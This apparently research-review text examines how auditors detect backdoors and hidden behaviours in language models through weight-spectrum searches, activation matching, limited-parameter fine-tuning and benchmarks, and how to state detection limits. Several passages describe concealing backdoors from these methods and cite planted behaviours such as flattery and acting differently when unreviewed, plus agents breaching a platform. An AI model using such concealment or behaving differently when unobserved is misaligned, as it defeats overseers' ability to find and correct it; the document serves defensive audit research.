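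In one study, researchers planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters, training one of the backdoors in two ways, which produced six models. They also trained a second version of each with a penalty for behaving differently from the base model on clean prompts. Using only the top four directions of each matrix, the best method placed a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens for 11 of the 12 models. The penalty barely affected this method, but it pushed the same words far down the lists produced by two methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text. The output comparison that found most of Bulut's backdoors relied on similar traces in the outputs, so an attacker could probably train those away too.

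Attackers can also evade the weight-based search, because it examines only the matrices that write to the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from it by training only the matrices that read from the stream.

The study's controls may be its most useful part. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers, so that it had no backdoor. They searched for the trigger in the matrices that read the residual stream. In some backdoored models it ranked first or second in the whole vocabulary, but it ranked just as high in the controls. They had found something that fine-tuning taught the model to read, and only a further test could show whether it activated anything harmful.

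Bulut used clean fine-tunes differently, as a null model. The reviewing language model read a page that compared each suspect with 22 clean fine-tunes of the same base and scored how unusual each row was. In one backdoored model, the row that exposed the backdoor scored 9.9. The most unusual row in each clean fine-tune scored between 5.8 and 14.2, so a cut-off on the score alone would have either missed the backdoor or also flagged clean models. The reviewer identified the row from its content, which showed that the update made "invalid" more likely where a web address should end in "test". *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) also uses clean fine-tunes of the same base as its reference and needs no poisoned examples.

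The content of the page also partly explains why Bulut's reviewer flagged none of the 48 adapters. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so one of the page's two tables, which covers only the last feed-forward block, was empty. The result therefore reflects the page's design at least as much as any limit on what an adapter's weights reveal. Detection also depended on the reviewer. The original reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 fully fine-tuned backdoored models, but a smaller open-weight language model that read their pages flagged none.

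### Methods that do not use the spectrum

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use fine-tuning to remove ordinary differences between a suspect model and a clean public one. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for those on which their activations still differ.

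The difference is large on the trigger and often noticeable on related prompts, so the method can be used without knowing the trigger. One planted backdoor responded only to people who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, ordinary Harry Potter questions were 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional series were 2.7 above. The trigger prompts of all eight backdoored models were at least 7 standard deviations from the average. The signal was weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, at 5.0 standard deviations for Qwen2.5 and 0.9 for DeepSeek. An arbitrary trigger string has no related prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect the method to find such a string from ordinary text.

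The researchers also made the Harry Potter backdoor harder to detect by adding a training penalty that kept the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's on ordinary and near-trigger prompts.

| Strength of penalty | Triggers that activate the backdoor | Standard deviations above average | Rank among 518 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.24 | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 1.64 | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 2.06 | 22 |
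| 50 | 13% | 0.91 | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot hide the backdoor without sacrificing it, but their table only partly supports this. With a penalty of 10, the backdoor still works on almost half of its triggers, while the related prompts have dropped just outside the top 5%, the region they treat as suspicious. An attacker who can try the trigger several times might accept that success rate.

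This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring how detection varies with a backdoor's strength. It covers one backdoor and one model per setting, and stronger backdoors did not always rank higher. The one that worked 31% of the time ranked above the one that worked 48% of the time. The penalty also trains the model to conceal the backdoor, so the table cannot separate the effect of weakness from that of concealment. In a separate test without the penalty, the signal passed the top-5% mark within a few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably.

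Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test a model for a specific behaviour they suspect it has. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of that behaviour but let training change only a small random share of the adapter's parameters, typically 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context learns it faster than one that doesn't. If training can change too few parameters, neither model learns anything, and if it can change nearly all of them, both learn equally well.

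Kane and colleagues planted five behaviours, such as flattering faulty reasoning, that appeared only when the system prompt said nobody would review the answers. None of ten prompting attacks distinguished these models from clean controls, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished all five from their controls. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's occasional false claims to have run code. Training 5% of the model's parameters produced 64% of the score reached by training all of them, compared with 0% for two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model.

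The method missed the planted laziness when the auditor had no control model and compared behaviours within one suspect, because all five models were slow to learn laziness, including the one in which it was planted. Kane and colleagues say that they have not established false-negative or false-positive rates. The auditor also needs examples of the behaviour in advance, which is an advantage similar to already having a candidate direction in a matrix test.

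### AuditBench

Most of the studies so far used their own models, so their hit rates are hard to compare. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a shared set of 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. Each behaviour was planted by training on either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing.

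An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second model to write many varied text openings for the investigated model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Tools that examine a model's internals did worse overall. On models trained with documents and the milder training against confession, five such tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They gave little or no help on the other models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an audit could miss a behaviour even when a tool produced useful evidence of it, because the agent ignored the evidence, mistook it for noise or failed to turn it into a correct guess.

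None of the 13 sets of tools examined weight differences, so the benchmark gives no direct evidence about spectral searches. The hit rate depended heavily on which behaviour the researchers planted and how they planted it. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. With the best tool, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models trained on documents, but the gains on models trained on conversations were modest.

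### Hit rates at a few strengths

To measure a threshold, researchers would have to plant the same behaviour at decreasing strengths until the search stopped finding it. The table shows what each study varied.

| Study | What varied | Did weakening the behaviour end detection? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Training step, from 100 to 500 | No; the lowest hit rate was 64.6% |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Kind of backdoor and method of concealment | Not tested |
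| Bulut | Share of poisoned training data, from 4% to 22% | Not tested; only backdoors that worked counted |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Training steps and a penalty, for one backdoor | The signal faded, but at no clear strength |
| Kane and colleagues | Share of parameters that training could change | Not tested |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Behaviour and training method | Not tested |

Zhong and Raghunathan saved checkpoints of nine of their fully fine-tuned models at five points in training, and the backdoors matured at around step 250. The hit rate was below 100% only at step 100 or 200, and only in models with several alternative triggers. This fits the idea that weaker features are harder to find, but even the weakest checkpoint was far from undetectable, and the researchers saved none before step 100.

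Some of the studies also exclude weak behaviours by design. Bulut counted a backdoored model only if the backdoor worked on at least 95% of triggered prompts. Kane and colleagues tested their method on seven smaller AuditBench models that they chose because the planted behaviour showed clearly. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one of their models on data in which half of the examples contained the trigger. These choices are sensible for showing that a method can work, but they leave out the range in which a threshold would lie.

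These tests therefore measure hit rates at a few strengths but do not locate the threshold. A high hit rate is compatible with almost any threshold below the tested strength. In the 4096 by 4096 example, an SVD would almost never miss a spike at either 1.5 or 15 times the threshold, so an auditor who saw 100% success could not tell which of the two had been tested.

Training steps, the share of poisoned examples and the rate at which a trigger works are all related to the strength of a planted behaviour, but none converts directly into the size of a spike relative to the noise in ΔW. In Bulut's dilution experiment, for example, the number of poisoned examples stayed at 200 while the harmless examples increased from 700 to 5,200, so the background changes in ΔW probably grew even where the backdoor worked equally well. Adding artificial spikes of known size to the matrix under test would avoid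 the need for this conversion.

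## Whether an audit can state what it would have missed

Auditors in neighbouring fields already publish the limits of their tests. In 2026 several groups did this for benchmark contamination, which happens when questions from a public benchmark end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. An auditor who finds no contamination, like one who finds nothing in a weight matrix, can't tell whether the model is clean or the test is too weak.

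### Power calculations for contamination audits

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, start from a simple model of the evidence. The auditor runs the model on m benchmark questions and computes a score for each, such as how predictable the model finds the text. Scores follow a distribution P₀ for questions outside the training data and P₁ for questions in it. If a fraction α of the benchmark was in the training data, the score of a randomly chosen question follows the mixture

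Q = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁.

The best possible test depends on α, m and a number ρ that measures how far apart the two distributions are. For each possible score, let r be its probability under P₁ divided by its probability under P₀. Then ρ² is the average of (r − 1)² over questions outside the training data. If training leaves no trace in the scores, ρ is zero and no test can work. The second-moment argument that gives the threshold for a hidden spike also gives a limit here:

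detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + ½√((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1).

With ρ = 1, 100 questions and 5% of the benchmark exposed, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect the contamination at most 32% of the time. Reliable detection needs αρ√m well above zero, so if the exposed fraction is half as large, the test needs four times as many questions.

Auditors do not know ρ, but they can measure how well their own score separates the two groups. The efficacy e is the difference between the score's averages on exposed and unexposed questions, divided by its standard deviation on unexposed ones, and it is never larger than ρ. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, the smallest detectable fraction is about

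2.486/(e√m).

With e = 1 and 1,000 questions, this is 7.9%. The auditor can calculate it before the audit, given some questions known to be in the training data and some known not to be.

Shihab and colleagues tested the formula on nine combinations of model and text collection, using the sample sizes at which it predicted 80% detection, but the actual rates were between 1% and 74%. The efficacy measurements were reliable, so the likely cause is that the formula's Gaussian approximation fails for samples this small. When they instead simulated the exact test on the measured scores, the recommended sample sizes gave detection rates of 78.5% to 92% in eight cases. In the ninth, the simulation never reached the target and the method made no recommendation. This is a reason to simulate the actual search in a weight audit instead of quoting c^(1/4).

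Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, came closer to what a weight audit would need by planting effects of known size in their own data. Their audit compares a model's accuracy on the public wording of a question with its accuracy on newly written versions that have the same answer. It found no sign of contamination in five open models on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks. To find out what the audit could have detected, they changed some of the real results at random so that the model appeared to be right only on the public wording.

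On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the basic comparison detected a planted advantage of 5 percentage points in 56% of simulated audits and a 10-point advantage in 95%. The official rule was stricter because it also required the advantage to exceed what rewording alone might cause, which was estimated from questions that had never been public. That rule detected a 10-point advantage in only 5% of audits, so its negative results exclude only very large advantages.

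### Decoys and shuffled errors

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) studies audits that look for patterns in a model's mistakes, such as more errors on long inputs. An auditor who checks many properties will find some large differences in error rate by chance. The paper's procedure, JANUS, shuffles each property's yes/no labels across the examples to make "decoy" properties, then uses the differences these decoys produce to set a threshold. A pattern that passes the threshold must then appear again, with a difference of at least 10 points, in held-out examples.

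To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues kept the real property labels and shuffled the model's errors. Any pattern that JANUS confirms after this shuffle is false. In the audit with the most properties, it confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.5% of 50,000 shuffles. Increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 reduced this rate to 3.7%.

They also simulated audits of the same size with one real pattern built in. The table shows how often JANUS confirmed it.

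| Audit | Examples | 5-point difference | 10 points | 15 points | Difference confirmed about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-lookup questions | 160 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| MuSiQue benchmark | 150 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| LongBench v2 benchmark | 115 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46 to 47 points |

On the real data, JANUS confirmed six patterns in the table-lookup questions, some of which the researchers had deliberately made harder, and none on the two public benchmarks. The simulation results in the table show that JANUS would probably have missed a real 15-point difference on those benchmarks, so the lack of confirmed patterns does not establish that the model's errors there were evenly spread.

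A hit rate at one strength is less informative about what an audit would miss. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict outcomes after a stroke. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60% of those failed the test the researchers had set in advance. Two of the three kinds of flaw always shifted the prediction by one unit of log-odds, so the study cannot show how small a flaw the auditor would still have found.

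### Random networks as a control

Interpretability research has often lacked even the half of this calibration that measures false alarms. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with Gaussian random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then explained each feature and tried to predict from the explanation which tokens activated the feature.

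In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control with random noise in place of the token embeddings scored close to chance, so the method did not give everything a high score. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve enough of the structure of language for an autoencoder to find explainable features. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

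Another statistic, the range of tokens each feature responded to, did separate the trained model from the random networks. Features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while most features in the random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. An auditor who ran the random control first would know which statistic to rely on.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features, so they would probably miss a rare backdoor trigger.

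On a real language model, autoencoders with some parts fixed at or near random values had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did equally well at editing the model's behaviour. Only planted features can measure how often a method misses something real, because a random control measures how often it finds something in a network that learned nothing.

### A detection limit for a weight matrix

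A weight auditor could combine these practices as follows. The procedure is based on the results above and the theory of spikes, but none of the studies cited here has carried it out.

1. Fix the whole search in advance, including how it estimates the noise level and what counts as a finding.
2. Choose a false-alarm rate and set the cut-off with clean models, or with simulated matrices if no clean models are available.
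3. Run the search on the suspect matrix and record the result.
4. Draw random unit vectors u and v, add θuvᵀ to the suspect matrix, and repeat the entire search. Do this many times for each of several strengths θ.
5. Plot the share of added spikes that the search finds against θ. For recovery, count a spike as found only if the overlap with u or v is above a chosen level.
6. Report the strength at which the search finds 95% of the spikes.
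7. Convert that strength into a change in the layer's output. On an aligned input a, a spike adds θ‖a‖ along u.

The auditor has to re-estimate the noise after adding each spike, because a strong spike can raise the noise estimate and cause the search to miss it. About 60 spikes at each strength are enough for a useful statement. If the search finds all of 59 random spikes at one strength, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would find at least 95% of such spikes.

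A theorem by Shmalo explains why the results should depend so little on which random directions the auditor draws. The suspect matrix takes the place of the noise. It can be fixed, with all the randomness coming from u and v, provided that its singular values approach a limiting distribution as the matrix grows and the largest one approaches the edge of that distribution.

When the directions are random, the sums that determine whether an outlier appears become plain averages over the matrix's singular values, as in the earlier derivation of the threshold. The outlier's position and the overlap then depend only on the spike's strength and those singular values. Shmalo notes that this holds even if the noise has correlated entries or uneven variance, because the random directions average over such structure.

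The auditor can check the simulation against a predicted curve, calculated by putting the observed singular values into φ and ψ, the averages defined earlier for rectangular matrices. If the two curves are very different, the code may have a mistake or the theory may not apply to the matrix.

Trained matrices often already have outliers, which violate the theorem's condition on the largest singular value. The averaging argument still works above the largest existing outlier, and the simulation doesn't need the condition. The theorem also covers several spikes added at once, but adding them one at a time keeps them from mixing.

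### An invented example

In this invented example, an auditor examines the weight difference ΔW for one 4096 by 4096 matrix. The numbers come from the formulas for independent noise rather than from a real model. Apart from a few outliers, the singular values of ΔW match noise with a standard deviation of 0.0002 per entry, so the spectral threshold is again 0.0128 and the bulk edge is 0.0256.

The auditor also has several hundred clean fine-tunes of the same base model. These have outliers too, because ordinary training adds features. In 5% of them, the largest singular value of this matrix is above 0.040, so the auditor uses 0.040 as the cut-off. The suspect's largest singular value is 0.037, so the auditor reports nothing.

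The auditor then adds random spikes to the suspect's ΔW.

| Strength of added spike | Singular value it produces | Share above the cut-off | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0200 | 0.0282 | 0% | 0.59 |
| 0.0300 | 0.0355 | 0% | 0.82 |
| 0.0350 | 0.0397 | 4% | 0.87 |
| 0.0355 | 0.0401 | 73% | 0.87 |
| 0.0360 | 0.0406 | Over 99% | 0.87 |

The share passes 95% at a strength of about 0.036, which is the detection limit. This limit is 2.8 times the spectral threshold, so an auditor who quoted the threshold instead would overstate what the search can find. A spike of strength 0.030 produces a clear outlier whose direction is 82% correct, but the search does not flag it because ordinary fine-tuning often produces outliers of that size. To lower the limit, the auditor would need a better way to distinguish harmful from harmless features, such as reading the directions as words.

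On an aligned input, a spike at the limit adds 0.036‖a‖ to the output along u. If the base matrix behaves like noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per entry, its output along u has a standard deviation of 0.02‖a‖. The search could therefore have missed a change of up to about 1.8 standard deviations in this layer's output along u.

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to this matrix alone. In a model with 224 such matrices, the auditor would expect about 11 false alarms and would have to raise the cut-offs, which would raise the detection limits too.

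### Objections to injected spikes

Random spikes measure an average case, but real features do not point in random directions, and some may be much harder to find. In the earlier example with noisy and quiet rows, a limit measured with random spikes would be too low for a feature that writes only to the quiet rows. An auditor can also inject spikes with more realistic directions, such as common activation directions, token vectors or small groups of neurons, and report the highest limit.

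That may still not be enough, as Opoku and Banahene found when they contaminated real models. They fine-tuned four small models on the public wording of 100 questions, with four training runs per model. Compared with questions left out of the training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the public wording and by 19 points on paraphrases absent from the training data. Their audit measures the difference between these two gains, so it could detect only about 6 points. They estimate that the audit missed 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%.

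Their earlier simulation planted effects that changed only the results on the public wording, so it measured sensitivity to that kind of effect and not to contamination in general. Artificial spikes could mislead a weight auditor in the same way. The type of exposure also mattered in experiments by Shihab and colleagues, where training on exact copies of the questions left a strong trace but training on the answers alone left none that they could distinguish from clean training. The objection stands until a weight auditor plants real behaviours by fine-tuning at several strengths and checks whether detection fails near the limit predicted from the artificial spikes.

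A related objection is that an attacker will not choose a feature at random. An attacker who knows the search method can place the feature in the rows where the search is weakest, or in a matrix it does not examine. A 95% detection rate for random spikes does not apply to features placed this way, or to features hidden so well that no efficient search can find them.

For a weight difference, however, the auditor can make a statement that holds against any attacker. The largest singular value of ΔW is the most by which it can stretch any vector. In the invented example, fine-tuning can change this matrix's output on an input a by at most 0.037‖a‖, whatever feature it added. This bound requires no injected spikes or noise model, but it does require a trusted base model, and it covers one matrix at a time. It is useless for the full weights, because their largest singular value includes everything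 the matrix normally does. The objection therefore invalidates any claim about the probability of finding an attacker's feature, but not this bound on the feature's effect.

If the suspect matrix already contains the feature the auditor is looking for, the added spikes measure how easily the search would find one more feature, but this makes little practical difference to the measured limit. One existing feature among 4,096 singular values hardly changes the averages that determine the threshold, and a random spike is nearly orthogonal to it. If there are many existing features, they interfere with the added spike much as they would with a real feature, so the measured limit includes their effect. The limit does not cover a feature that shares an input or output direction with others and merges with them, because random spikes almost never do this. Injecting spikes that partly overlap with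 known features would test for this case.

A behaviour spread over many layers is a more serious problem. Suppose the model has 64 matrices like the one in the example, and each contains a change of strength 0.035 that writes the same direction u. The search would miss nearly all of them. If every matrix received an aligned input of the same length, the changes would add up to 2.24‖a‖. The normal outputs along u, if independent, would have a combined standard deviation of 0.16‖a‖, so the total change would be 14 standard deviations.

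The auditor can inject the same u into all 64 matrices and search them jointly. With ideal noise, placing the matrices side by side lowers the spectral threshold for each change to 0.0045. At that strength the total is 1.8 standard deviations, about the same as the limit for a single matrix. In practice, features from ordinary fine-tuning would raise the joint cut-off. A joint search also fails if each layer writes a different direction for the next layer to read, so the objection still holds for behaviours that work this way.

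The last objection is that a feature's strength doesn't determine its importance. Two spikes with the same θ can have very different effects if later layers amplify one output direction and discard the other. Liu and Yang avoided this problem by adding flaws directly to the model's predictions, where one unit of log-odds has a clear meaning. A weight auditor could add a vector of length 0.036‖a‖ to the layer's output in many directions and measure how much the model's answers change. An optimiser could search for the directions with the largest effect.

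This would give the limit a practical meaning for the inputs and directions tested. It would not show whether an untested direction triggers something harmful, so this objection also stands. A detection limit bounds the size of a change in a layer's output, and a small change could still start a harmful behaviour.

### Proposals for reporting

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) is the fullest proposal for common standards. Its motivating example is two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticism at any time. Useful practices would gradually become shared guidelines, and a tracking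 system would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on.

Their sample guidelines include running every method on random or scrambled models and confirming that its results get worse. For methods that split activations into features, they recommend checking recall, the share of real cases that a feature detects. A curve of detection rate against spike strength would extend this check to weights. They warn against treating any checklist as proof of quality, and the same caution applies to a detection limit, which is meaningful only together with the search, false-alarm rate and type of spike that produced it.

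What an audit would miss also depends on the resources available to the auditor. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) proposes measuring this directly. A researcher with full access trains small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how much of the target model each can see, how many queries it can make and how large it is. This would show which combinations of resources give equally good audits.

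The three tasks they tested gave different answers:

- **Measuring a classifier's bias between two groups.** More queries and larger auditors helped most, while access to the model's internals added little.
- **Detecting answers that a developer had swapped.** Auditors who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries they made.
- **Detecting lies by language models.** Access to the hidden layer nearest the output gave most of the benefit. With that layer, 100 transcripts were slightly better than 3,000 transcripts without it.

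The lie detectors also did much worse on types of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and access, they averaged 0.99 on the type they were trained on and 0.67 on other types, where 0.5 is chance. More training data often lowered the score on other types. A detection limit measured with one type of planted feature could likewise fail to hold for another.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that future work could extend their framework to include access to weights. For a spectral search, access to the base model's weights could matter more than computing power, because the auditor needs them to compute ΔW. The auditor also needs clean fine-tunes of the same base to tell how large an ordinary outlier is.

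Outside auditors often have little control over these conditions. Goyal and colleagues describe the investigation that followed when autonomous OpenAI agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly.

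A developer could state the limit of a weight audit in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. For the invented case, the entry might read: "We searched one weight difference for unusual singular values, with a 5% false-alarm rate on clean fine-tunes. The search found 95% of random rank-one changes of strength 0.036. We did not test changes spread over several layers or designed to avoid this search." A regulator could ask for the same information, the code and the clean fine-tunes so that another auditor could repeat the measurement.
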